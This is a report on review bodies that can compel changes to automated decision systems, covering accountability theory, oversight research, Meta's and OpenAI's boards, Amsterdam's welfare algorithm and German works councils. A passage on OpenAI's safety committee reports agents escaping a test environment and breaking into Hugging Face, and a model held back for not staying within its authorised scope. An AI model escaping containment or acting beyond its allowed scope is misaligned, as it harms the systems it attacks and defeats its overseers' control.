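# Review bodies with power to change automated decision systems, and the evidence they need

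## What a review body with power to change an automated system does

Public agencies and companies use software to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, which benefit claims to investigate and which families a social worker should visit. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call this automated decision-making, whether the software makes the decision or only produces information that a person later uses to make it. An automated decision system is that software together with the people and rules around it, and its operator is the agency or company that runs it.

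A review body is a group of people who examine an automated decision system as a whole, deliberate, and decide whether it needs to change. Many can only advise the operator. Others can require the operator to change the system's goals, the limits it works within or the data it uses, unless the change proves infeasible or an appeal succeeds. How far their decisions bind the operator depends on the law that gives them their power.

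### What there is to change

In a hypothetical case, a city agency that pays housing benefit cannot check every claim, so its software scores each claim and investigators open the files with the highest scores. The system's objective is whatever the score predicts, which could be the chance that an investigator will find an overpayment, the sum the agency will recover, or the chance that the claimant lied. Each objective selects different people. A score for recovered money tends to select large households with large payments, while a score for any overpayment also selects people who misread a form. None of these objectives would direct investigators to claimants who are paid less than they are legally entitled to. Statistics cannot settle the choice of objective, because it depends on what the agency thinks its investigations are for.

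Developers of real systems face the same choice. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a child-protection tool that scores how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Its developers picked that outcome because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's records. But officials have some discretion over placements, so the score reflects their past decisions as well as danger to children.

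A constraint is a limit that the system must stay within while it pursues its objective, such as a cap on the share of honest claimants it flags. Whoever sets the cap decides how much lost public money justifies investigating one honest household.

Data practices cover what the system collects, uses, keeps and shares. Using nationality or a record of earlier investigations may make predictions more accurate, but it may also perpetuate old suspicions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues trained models to predict how people would behave as borrowers in a lending game. Accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.845 when they left out gender and nationality. The exact gap deserves little weight because the models were trained on only 528 people and the team had no separate test set, but somebody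 still has to decide whether such a loss of accuracy is acceptable.

Inspecting the model will not reveal most of this. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in a poor assumption made during design. They want reviewers to be able to follow the whole decision pathway, which is the chain of human choices and technical steps from the commissioning of the system to the effects of its decisions.

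### Accountability, and where an order fits in it

Much of the writing on accountable algorithms borrows its model from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the housing case, the agency is the actor, and it would have to explain why it chose to predict recovered money and show how often the score flags honest people. The review body is the forum, and it can question the agency on both points and judge its answers inadequate.

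The characteristic instrument of a body with power over automated systems is the revision order, a written and binding decision that a named objective, constraint or data practice must change by a set date. It belongs with the veto powers that let a forum "block or amend decisions made by the actor", which Bovens counts among the "consequences" an actor can face. Other consequences range from fines to bad publicity. Bovens uses that word instead of "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen often win redress for people without any formal power to punish.

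Hearing the operator's explanation matters as much as ordering a change. Bovens counts a bare instruction as control, since nobody has to justify anything. A review body that issued orders without hearing the operator would have control in this sense, but it would miss what the operator knows about why the system is the way it is and whether a change can work. Openness alone is also not enough, because an agency can publish its source code without ever being questioned about it.

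Another difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A vendor wrote the software, a data team supplied the files, a manager set the threshold, an investigator knocked on the door, and each can blame the others. One remedy is to hold the organisation itself to account. A revision order does this by binding the operator, which can then assign responsibility internally.

Bovens was writing about public authority, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) extends the reasoning to companies. It argues that anti-discrimination and consumer-protection law give companies duties to the public, and so make them the public's agents for certain purposes. The argument applies only within those duties, so it supports a say over how a lender treats applicants, but much less obviously over the rest of its business.

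### Appeals, checkers, audits and consultations

Several more familiar arrangements resemble this kind of review body but serve different purposes. Suppose irregular pay raises a claim's score in the housing system because past investigators often found undeclared work behind it. The agency then stops payments to a hotel cleaner who works only in summer and has declared all their income.

| Arrangement | What it examines | What it can fix | What it leaves in place |
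|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One decision, afterwards | The cleaner gets her money back | The next seasonal worker gets the same flag |
| Human checker | Each flagged claim, before the decision | A caseworker reads her payslips and closes the file | The link between irregular pay and a high score |
| Technical audit | The measured behaviour of the software | The agency learns that seasonal workers draw twice as many false flags | The agency's freedom to live with that result |
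| Public consultation | A plan or policy, usually in advance | A claimants' group warns the agency about seasonal pay | The agency's freedom to thank the group and carry on |
| System-level review with binding power | The whole decision pathway | The agency must take irregular pay out of the score | The cleaner's own case, for which she still needs an appeal |

Bovens notes that audit offices and ombudsmen can expose waste and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them and depend on a parliament to apply pressure. Consultation lets people give their views on a policy, but the agency has no duty to justify itself and nobody passes judgement at the end. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. A caseworker who opens only flagged files will not see the cases that the score wrongly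 left unflagged.

System-level review has a weakness too, because reviewers see harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A review body is over the loop, so it needs a working appeals process beneath it. Appeals can help the cleaner, and a run of successful appeals on the same ground is among the earliest signs that the system itself is at fault.

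### Green's case against relying on human overseers

Lawmakers rely heavily on people to check automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, and many of these let a person request human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

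Green first argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. He cites many studies of automation bias, in which people, including experts, defer to automated advice and scrutinise less, even after training. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges err in the other direction by often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations, often proposed as a remedy, led some experimental subjects to trust recommendations more even when these were wrong. Green attributes the problem to the task itself. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. He argues that intervening afterwards does not solve this, because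 people who have already been harmed must ask for it, and many lack the means or the knowledge.

The second criticism is that having a person check the system shields those higher up from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man on a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to use it, and a detective could not have reversed that choice by being more careful.

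Green proposes shifting oversight from individuals to institutions in two stages. An agency would first justify the system in writing. It would have to show that the use crosses no red line, such as a ban on police facial recognition, and that the algorithm has passed open and rigorous tests. It would also have to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs. People should decide alone if that need is high and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the algorithm can make most of the decision if the need is low and it is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency must show that the oversight works through laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and explain how it will continue monitoring.

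In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects the report. Green's model for local government is the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants a surveillance technology reports to the City Council on the technology's uses, impacts and governance. The council discusses the published report at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and has to answer the public's comments.

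### What later studies found

Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have since tested human oversight with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, or from one that did not, and were told which kind they had. Those with advice followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Replacing the model reduced gender bias, which the overseers had failed to do, but bias by nationality persisted.

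The best evidence against Green comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with teams of about five social workers who met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could consult the foster-care score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent among children in families whose scores were available, and the overall number of investigations did not rise. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances.

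The paper also estimates that the teams with the tool would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this comparison is a reconstruction, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide by itself. Gaps in harm between groups narrowed, but the change was not statistically significant by conventional standards. The trial was pre-registered, but it belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's lead developer.

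Other evidence is broadly similar. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found substantially smaller disparities in decisions people made with a tool's help than the tool would have produced alone. The evidence on judges is less clear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges frequently override the algorithm and that a subset of them outperform it, but the overall quality of the literature is low.

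Trained staff can use a score well when they hold information the software lacks and talk a case through together, so Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too sweeping. But the agency creates those conditions and can take them away by cutting the morning meeting or setting a quota. And even the best team of social workers cannot change what the score predicts. The child-protection trials are a reason to keep human discretion and to have someone with authority check that it still works.

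Green's second stage is more open to objection. He offers plenty of evidence that individuals misjudge algorithms but very little that councils judge them better, and he concedes that robust public participation "remains an open challenge". Councillors would be reading a report by the agency that wants the system, and a fluent explanation could mislead them as it misled the experimental subjects. Approval also comes before launch, although Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms changes over time. A body that can order changes to a running system could respond to such shifts, provided that its members get evidence they can understand and test.

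Setting up a review body follows a rough order. The body first needs legal power over the operator, then members and triggers (the events or dates that oblige it to open a review). The operator has to keep records along the whole decision pathway, starting well before anyone asks for them. From these records, staff assemble an evidence package containing the documents, test results and options for one decision, in a form that people without technical training can question. The body deliberates and, if it finds that the system must change, writes the revision order. Finally, someone measures whether the change happened, using an acceptance test set out in the order.

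## Deciding how binding the body's decisions are

A review body's legal power can range from a right to be heard to a right to rewrite the operator's rules. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for this range, called the Democracy Levels. The scale is meant for companies, governments and regulators that might hand some decisions about AI to a democratic process, meaning one in which the participants are equals at some essential stage. Elections and citizens' assemblies chosen by lot both qualify.

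The scale starts from an authority that can decide alone, here the operator, and shows which jobs it has given up at each level. The last column applies each level to the housing-benefit agency and its cap on wrongly flagged claimants.

| Level | What the operator has handed over | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The agency sets the cap itself |
| L1, inform | The operator asks for views when it likes, on a question it picks, and interprets the answer | A panel says the agency should flag fewer honest people, and staff decide what that means |
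| L2, specify | The body writes a finished decision, which takes effect unless the operator amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | The panel writes a cap of 5 percent, and it applies unless the agency can invoke one of the agreed grounds |
| L3, bind | The operator loses its veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the body's remit | The 5 percent cap applies unless an established procedure finds it unworkable |
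| L4, initiate | A condition fixed in advance opens a binding process | Every new version of the score opens a review of the cap |
| L5, set its own rules | Several bodies that check one another also decide when and how reviews happen | The bodies add a new trigger after a run of successful appeals |

At L1 the panel can be vague, because agency staff will interpret what it says. At L2 it has to write a rule that staff can apply without interpretation, which takes more time and evidence and probably a lawyer. At L4, unlike L3, the agency no longer chooses whether to consult the panel. A body with binding powers can go for years without deciding anything if it meets only when the operator convenes it, so a body that issues revision orders needs L4. It can usually do without L5, which raises the further problem of who oversees a body that sets its own rules.

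An organisation can choose different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of an AI company that decides on model releases at L2 and on the rules for training its models at L4. A binding decision can also expire after two years, or when a model passes a particular test.

### When a body is ready for binding power

The levels measure how much power has moved, not whether the new decision-makers will use it well. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add three groups of conditions. The first, process quality, concerns whether the body's members represent the people affected, have the information they need, deliberate properly, reach decisions that someone can act on, withstand manipulation, and keep records that outsiders can follow. The second, delegation, requires the operator to commit to the outcome, fit the process into its operations, and be legally and technically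 able to bind itself. The third, trust, requires that the public know about the process, be willing to take part, and accept it as legitimate, and that somebody monitor whether the operator keeps its word.

Raising the level while these conditions are poor risks "binding to a poorly made decision". Suppose the housing panel orders a cap of 1 percent without having seen that the score would miss most large overpayments at that setting. An agency that had only asked for advice could point out the problem and choose another figure. Under L3, it would have to carry out the order or argue that the order is infeasible, even though its objection is that the decision is bad.

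The conditions are guiding questions that call for a qualitative judgement, so two fair-minded assessors could disagree about whether a body is ready. They also give a reluctant operator an excuse to keep the body advisory. The agency controls much of what the panel sees, so it could withhold the figures on missed overpayments and then cite the panel's ignorance as a reason not to give it binding powers. Where the operator causes the weakness, the remedy is to give the body a right to the evidence.

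### Bodies that companies create for themselves

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board of outsiders that rules on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. Ovadya and colleagues put these rulings at L4 because they are binding and routine. The board also gives opinions on the policies behind the posts, but these are advisory, which puts them at L1. So the board can restore a wrongly deleted post, but Meta can keep the rule that led to its deletion. Ovadya and colleagues add that the board was not designed to represent the public, so even its L4 rulings transfer power without making the result democratic.

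The board's authority comes from a charter that Meta published in 2019, and no public authority is a party to it. If Meta ignored a ruling, the board's main recourse would be to say so publicly. That could hurt a company that created the board partly to win trust, and Bovens would count it as a consequence, but it would not legally compel Meta to comply, as a court order would.

In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a language model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It also used one of the clauses to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate this process as L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed the criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting principles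 beforehand. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made it L3, but Anthropic made no such promise, so nobody could enforce the result.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a much firmer legal basis. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. California's Attorney General, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object in return for commitments in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

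Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security, and send the Attorney General a copy. On these matters, the company's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

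The committee's power comes close to L3 of the Democracy Levels, but its membership is nothing like L3 because it consists of directors and no member of the public takes part. A strict reading of the levels would leave OpenAI at L0.

Unlike Meta's charter, the memorandum lets an outsider go to court. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's Attorney General obtained parallel commitments, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. The California text provides that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but also that the nonprofit will notify the Attorney General of material changes to that authority,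 which leaves room for argument about how far the nonprofit could reduce it. Enforcement depends on the Attorney General's willingness to act, since ChatGPT users are not parties to the agreement.

There is little evidence of what the committee has done. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases", but declined to say whether it ever had. In May 2026 he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. The dates, models and reasons remain undisclosed. The two delay requests show that the committee has some influence, but because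 they met no resistance, they do not show what would happen if the company refused.

The committee faced a harder test the following July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. According to Not For Private Gain, outsiders don't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures that led up to the attack. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. By September, OpenAI had not published the approval contract or named the second nonprofit-only director, who is due by late October. Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, but it also lists the commitments the company has kept, including the power to halt releases.

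At the end of September, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems said the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to worries among OpenAI's researchers. Neither article mentions the committee, so the year's most prominent halt is not evidence that the committee's power works.

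OpenAI's record with internal safety teams suggests why the outside party matters. It has dissolved three, most recently the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Management could do that on its own authority, but abolishing the committee would breach OpenAI's agreement with a state official. A company can bind itself to the extent that it gives an outsider the right to enforce its promises. OpenAI gave that right when it needed the official's consent to something else.

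### What advice achieved in Amsterdam

Public bodies also set up advisers they are free to ignore. Amsterdam did so while building Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reconstructs the project's history from city documents and interviews. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant, left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate.

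In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the members were still opposed. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They argued that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

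The city accepted part of this. It cut the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age, but did not agree to stop the project. In the terms used here, the council influenced a data practice but not the objective. The elected city council had even less influence, since its members first heard of the pilot in the month officials planned to start it.

Testing in May 2022 bore out some of the members' fears. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis of the model, gives four ways of comparing how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

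| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who warranted no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Officials chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations should fall evenly on both groups. The choice is defensible, but it determines who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ in how often they warrant investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure will widen it on another.

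The developers then adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. They piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was also biased in a new direction. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

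A threshold set too low probably caused the excess of flags, but nobody could explain the reversed bias so easily. The project manager wanted another 12 months to work on it. In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

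According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the pilot instead "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and stopped because the city council shared the Participation Council's concerns. The journalists' version is more credible, since it rests on figures that the city itself supplied and on what the alderman told the council. Those figures have limits, though. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, and according to Lighthouse Reports it could not compare the pilot with the work of caseworkers, because the model had replaced them at that stage.

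If the Participation Council had held a veto, it would have ended Smart Check more than a year before the pilot. That would have saved money and spared some applicants an investigation they did not deserve, but it would also have left the existing process in place. While building the model, the city had discovered that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When the pilot stopped, the city went back to those caseworkers. Council member Anke van der Vliet told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the members had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The council could have changed that process if it had the power to revise the whole decision pathway, but not with a veto over the software alone.

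The Participation Council no longer exists in that form. The city council repealed the ordinance that created it, following a December 2023 proposal by the mayor and aldermen (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing does not show that Smart Check was the reason. But an adviser is in a weak position to object if the government it advises can abolish it, and the problem is worse for a body with binding powers, because an operator has more reason to want it gone.

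### Lafont's objection to binding decisions by lot

Ovadya and colleagues draw most of their examples from assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, often called mini-publics. A lottery can produce a group that resembles the population in age, income and background, and its members can then spend days on a subject that most people never study. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont sees this as a reason to keep such groups advisory. Her argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) has six steps.

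1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can shape the laws they live under and can see those laws as ones they could reasonably endorse.
2. Deliberation changes the people who take part in it. By the end, their views no longer mirror those of the public, which has not heard the same evidence.
3. An outsider cannot assume that she would have ended up with the majority of the members, because they disagree among themselves and she does not know which side shares her values.
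4. Outsiders did not choose the members and cannot remove them.
5. If the group's decision binds, outsiders therefore have to obey a judgement that they have no particular reason to share and no means of controlling. Lafont calls this blind deference.
6. Blind deference is incompatible with self-government.

Lafont would keep mini-publics, but she thinks they should address their fellow citizens and leave the decision to the wider political process. They could, for instance, warn citizens about a neglected problem or contest a majority's settled view.

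In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who defends assemblies chosen by lot, gives the main reply to the fourth step. Citizens can authorise a system without choosing the people in it, for example by voting to create an assembly and approving how it selects members. A lottery also gives everyone an equal chance to hold power, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. People outside the assembly can keep some control if it works in the open, gives its reasons and can be challenged through a process such as a referendum.

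James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after it discusses an issue. His answer to the third step is that a good sample shows what the public would think if it had the chance to consider the matter properly, which gives an outsider some reason to trust the result. In "Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference" (2020), Robert Goodin objects to the fifth step. As his title suggests, there is a middle position between agreeing with a decision on its merits and accepting it blindly. People take that position whenever they rely on someone whose methods they have reason to trust.

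Of the three answers, Fishkin's is the weakest defence of binding power. It relies on what most people would think after deliberation, but as Lafont pointed out, an outsider may not be among them. Landemore's is stronger, but only where a vote took place. A city council that sets up a review body by ordinance can claim to have authorised it on the voters' behalf, whereas no electorate authorised Meta's Oversight Board.

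Much of the argument also applies to bodies that are not chosen by lottery. Any group that studies a system for weeks will learn things that outsiders do not know, so the second and third steps hold for a parliamentary committee as much as for a mini-public. The fourth step fails for elected bodies because voters can remove their representatives, which is why Lafont accepts deference to a parliament. Whether it holds for a stakeholder body depends on the person affected. Employees can vote out their representatives on a works council, but a customer denied a loan by the same software cannot. The fourth step applies fully to appointed bodies such as the Oversight Board and OpenAI's committee, which, unlike a mini-public, do not even resemble the public.

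Private companies differ at the first step. Users of a social network never governed it, so they lose no self-government when a board overrules Meta's executives. They were already deferring to those executives, who owed them fewer explanations than the board does. Voters, by contrast, can influence a housing agency through the city council, if slowly, and a review body with the last word would remove some decisions from their control. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest against a body with power over government systems, and it supports leaving elected politicians a way to overrule that body in public.

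### Four degrees of power

Advice with a duty to reply is the easiest arrangement to set up, and an agency can usually adopt it without new legislation. It suits a body whose methods are untried, because a mistaken recommendation does little damage. In its own guidelines, published by Open Research Amsterdam, the city promises to explain its choices honestly and clearly, and accepts that some decisions will go against citizens' advice. A promise to explain constrains the operator only if it must answer each recommendation in writing, with reasons, before going ahead. Under such a rule, Amsterdam would have had to respond to the argument about the 3 percent before testing its model on anyone's application, though it could still have gone ahead with the test.

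A veto suits decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a powerful model or linking two sensitive databases. The body needs less expertise to use it, since refusing a proposal is easier than designing a better one. The drawback, as Amsterdam illustrates, is that a veto preserves whatever already exists, including a biased manual process, and gives the body no power to change a system that the operator is content to leave alone.

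Under a default with limited override (L2), the body's decision takes effect unless the operator can establish one of a short list of grounds, so an agency that does nothing has to comply. How binding the decision is depends heavily on how those grounds are worded. "Operational reasons" would cover almost anything, while "the change would breach a statute" or "the change would delay payments to more than a stated number of claimants" can be checked. It also matters who rules on the override. If the city council does so by open vote, elected politicians keep the last word and voters can see how they use it, which meets much of Lafont's objection. If the agency itself rules, the body's decisions will tend to become closer to advice.

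A full power of revision, at L3 or L4, makes most sense where the people affected cannot protect themselves by leaving. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest moral case for giving up control when a decision burdens third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Housing-benefit claimants fit this description well because they cannot get the benefit from another agency. This power also prevents an operator with a financial interest in the present system from waiting out its critics. It needs the most safeguards: a narrow remit, a feasibility test, an appeal, and preferably an expiry date, so that a mistaken order does not last forever.

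The housing agency could sensibly combine the last two. The score's objective is a political choice, so the city council should be able to overrule the body on it. The cap on wrongly flagged claimants and the use of data such as irregular pay are narrower questions. The body can hear all the relevant evidence on them, and its decisions can bind the agency for two years at a time. A new body might begin with overridable decisions on everything and gain the stronger power later, because Ovadya and colleagues warn that taking on too much at once can backfire. The founding law should set the date and conditions for that change, because an agency that judges when its reviewers are ready has an incentive to keep delaying.

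## Laws that let a body compel changes to a system

The review body described for the housing agency would need its own law. Existing laws let various bodies compel changes to automated systems, but legislators wrote each for a narrower purpose, such as protecting employees from surveillance or patients from dangerous experiments, so each covers only part of a system.

More of these laws apply to a delivery company than to a housing agency, so it is a better example here. Suppose the company's app scores couriers on speed and offers the best shifts to the highest scorers. Speed is the objective. A rule that a courier can lose at most two shifts for one slow week would be a constraint. The app also records couriers' locations, even after they log off, which is a data practice.

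### German works councils

Employees in Germany can elect a works council to represent the staff of one establishment, roughly a workplace with its own management. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination when the employer introduces or uses technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, as quoted by the Bundestag's research service. The courts ask only whether a device is objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for (Hornung and Lurtz, 2018). A literal reading of "intended" would exclude most software, but under the courts' test the courier score clearly qualifies, and so does much ordinary office software that records who did what and when.

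Co-determination is much stronger than consultation because the employer needs the works council's consent beforehand. According to the German legal publisher Haufe, a measure introduced without that consent has no effect against employees. The two sides normally sign a written works agreement. *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025), by the law firm GÖRG, lists the usual contents: what the system is for, who has access to it, which other systems it connects to, and how far it may monitor conduct and performance.

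When they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Section 76 of the Act sets out the procedure:

1. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members.
2. They agree on a neutral chair, and if they fail, the labour court appoints one.
3. The committee hears both sides and votes without the chair.
4. If that vote produces no majority, the members deliberate again and the chair votes too.
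5. The decision replaces the missing agreement and binds both sides. Either can ask a labour court to overturn it, but has only two weeks to argue that the committee exceeded its discretion.

The council's veto therefore lasts only until the committee rules. Suppose the couriers' council demands the two-shift limit and a ban on using the score in disciplinary talks, and the company rejects both. The committee could impose the limit but allow managers to use the score, and the council would have to accept the ruling. On the Democracy Levels, the employer has reached L3 because it has lost its veto, but the committee and its chair now make the final decision.

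Much of the council's bargaining strength comes from delay, because the employer wants to start using its software and negotiations, GÖRG complains, typically take months. The law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) describes the consequences of going ahead without agreement. A labour court can block the launch of a system or suspend one already in use, and it may find that employees were not obliged to follow instructions based on the system. The council can also claim its rights over software that the employer installed before the council existed, even if nobody objected at the time.

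Section 87 gives the council more influence over how the employer uses a score than over what the score rewards. Sections 94 and 95 come closer to governing what it rewards, because they require the employer to agree with the council on the principles it uses to assess staff and on its guidelines for selecting them, including for dismissal. If the delivery company used its score to decide whom to make redundant, the council could argue that speed should count for less than length of service. It could not use either provision to stop the company from competing on fast delivery.

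The council also represents only employees. If the same company ran software that blocked customers it suspected of fraud, nobody on the conciliation committee would represent those customers. Public employees in Germany elect staff councils under separate laws. A staff council at the housing agency might limit how the software tracks caseworkers, but it has no mandate to decide which claimants the agency investigates.

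### How German courts have narrowed the right

In December 2024 the Hesse Regional Labour Court ruled that data protection is not a compulsory subject of this bargaining. A conciliation committee had settled the works agreement for personnel software called HCM People Engine. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025), the works council challenged the agreement because it lacked comprehensive data protection rules and did too little about the processing of employee data in the United States.

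The court upheld the agreement. Section 87 applies only where no statute already governs a matter, and the court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already governs this one. A conciliation committee cannot impose data protection terms of its own. The two sides may still agree on such terms voluntarily, as long as the terms do not weaken the GDPR's protection.

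The distinction between monitoring and data protection is narrow. The agreement that the court upheld specified when the employer could use log data to check performance and behaviour, so a committee can still settle such questions. For example, it could decide whether a manager may judge a courier by her location records, but not whether the company may send those records to a server in the United States.

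The ruling lets an employer choose, without bargaining, among the practices the GDPR allows. There may be several, because the GDPR relies on broad tests, such as whether the processing is necessary. GÖRG, which welcomes the ruling, is therefore too optimistic in calling fears for employees' rights "completely unfounded" on the grounds that the employer must obey the GDPR anyway. The ruling comes from a regional court, and Simmons & Simmons note that others may not follow it.

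In an earlier case, Hamburg's labour court ruled in January 2024 that an employer did not need its works council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT, because they used it in a browser through their own accounts. OpenAI could record what they did, but their employer could not. heise online's *Digitalization & AI* summarises the ruling as meaning that companies need not always involve the council when they introduce such tools. The same reasoning would not apply to a company account with a dashboard showing each employee's activity. The council's right under section 87(1) no. 6 depends closely on surveillance. It would not cover a tool that gives caseworkers bad advice but reveals nothing about them to their employer, even if the tool did a great deal of harm.

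The third limit is that workers can elect their own council only if their establishment has its own management, and neither an app nor a shared roster can replace that management. An international food delivery company divided its German business into hub cities, which had local managers, and remote cities, where couriers took instructions from an app. Couriers in several remote cities elected their own councils in 2022 and 2023, and the company challenged the elections in court. Eurofound's *Germany* (2026) reports that the Federal Labour Court confirmed on 28 January 2026 that the elections were void. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) reports that regional courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg had already reached the same view.

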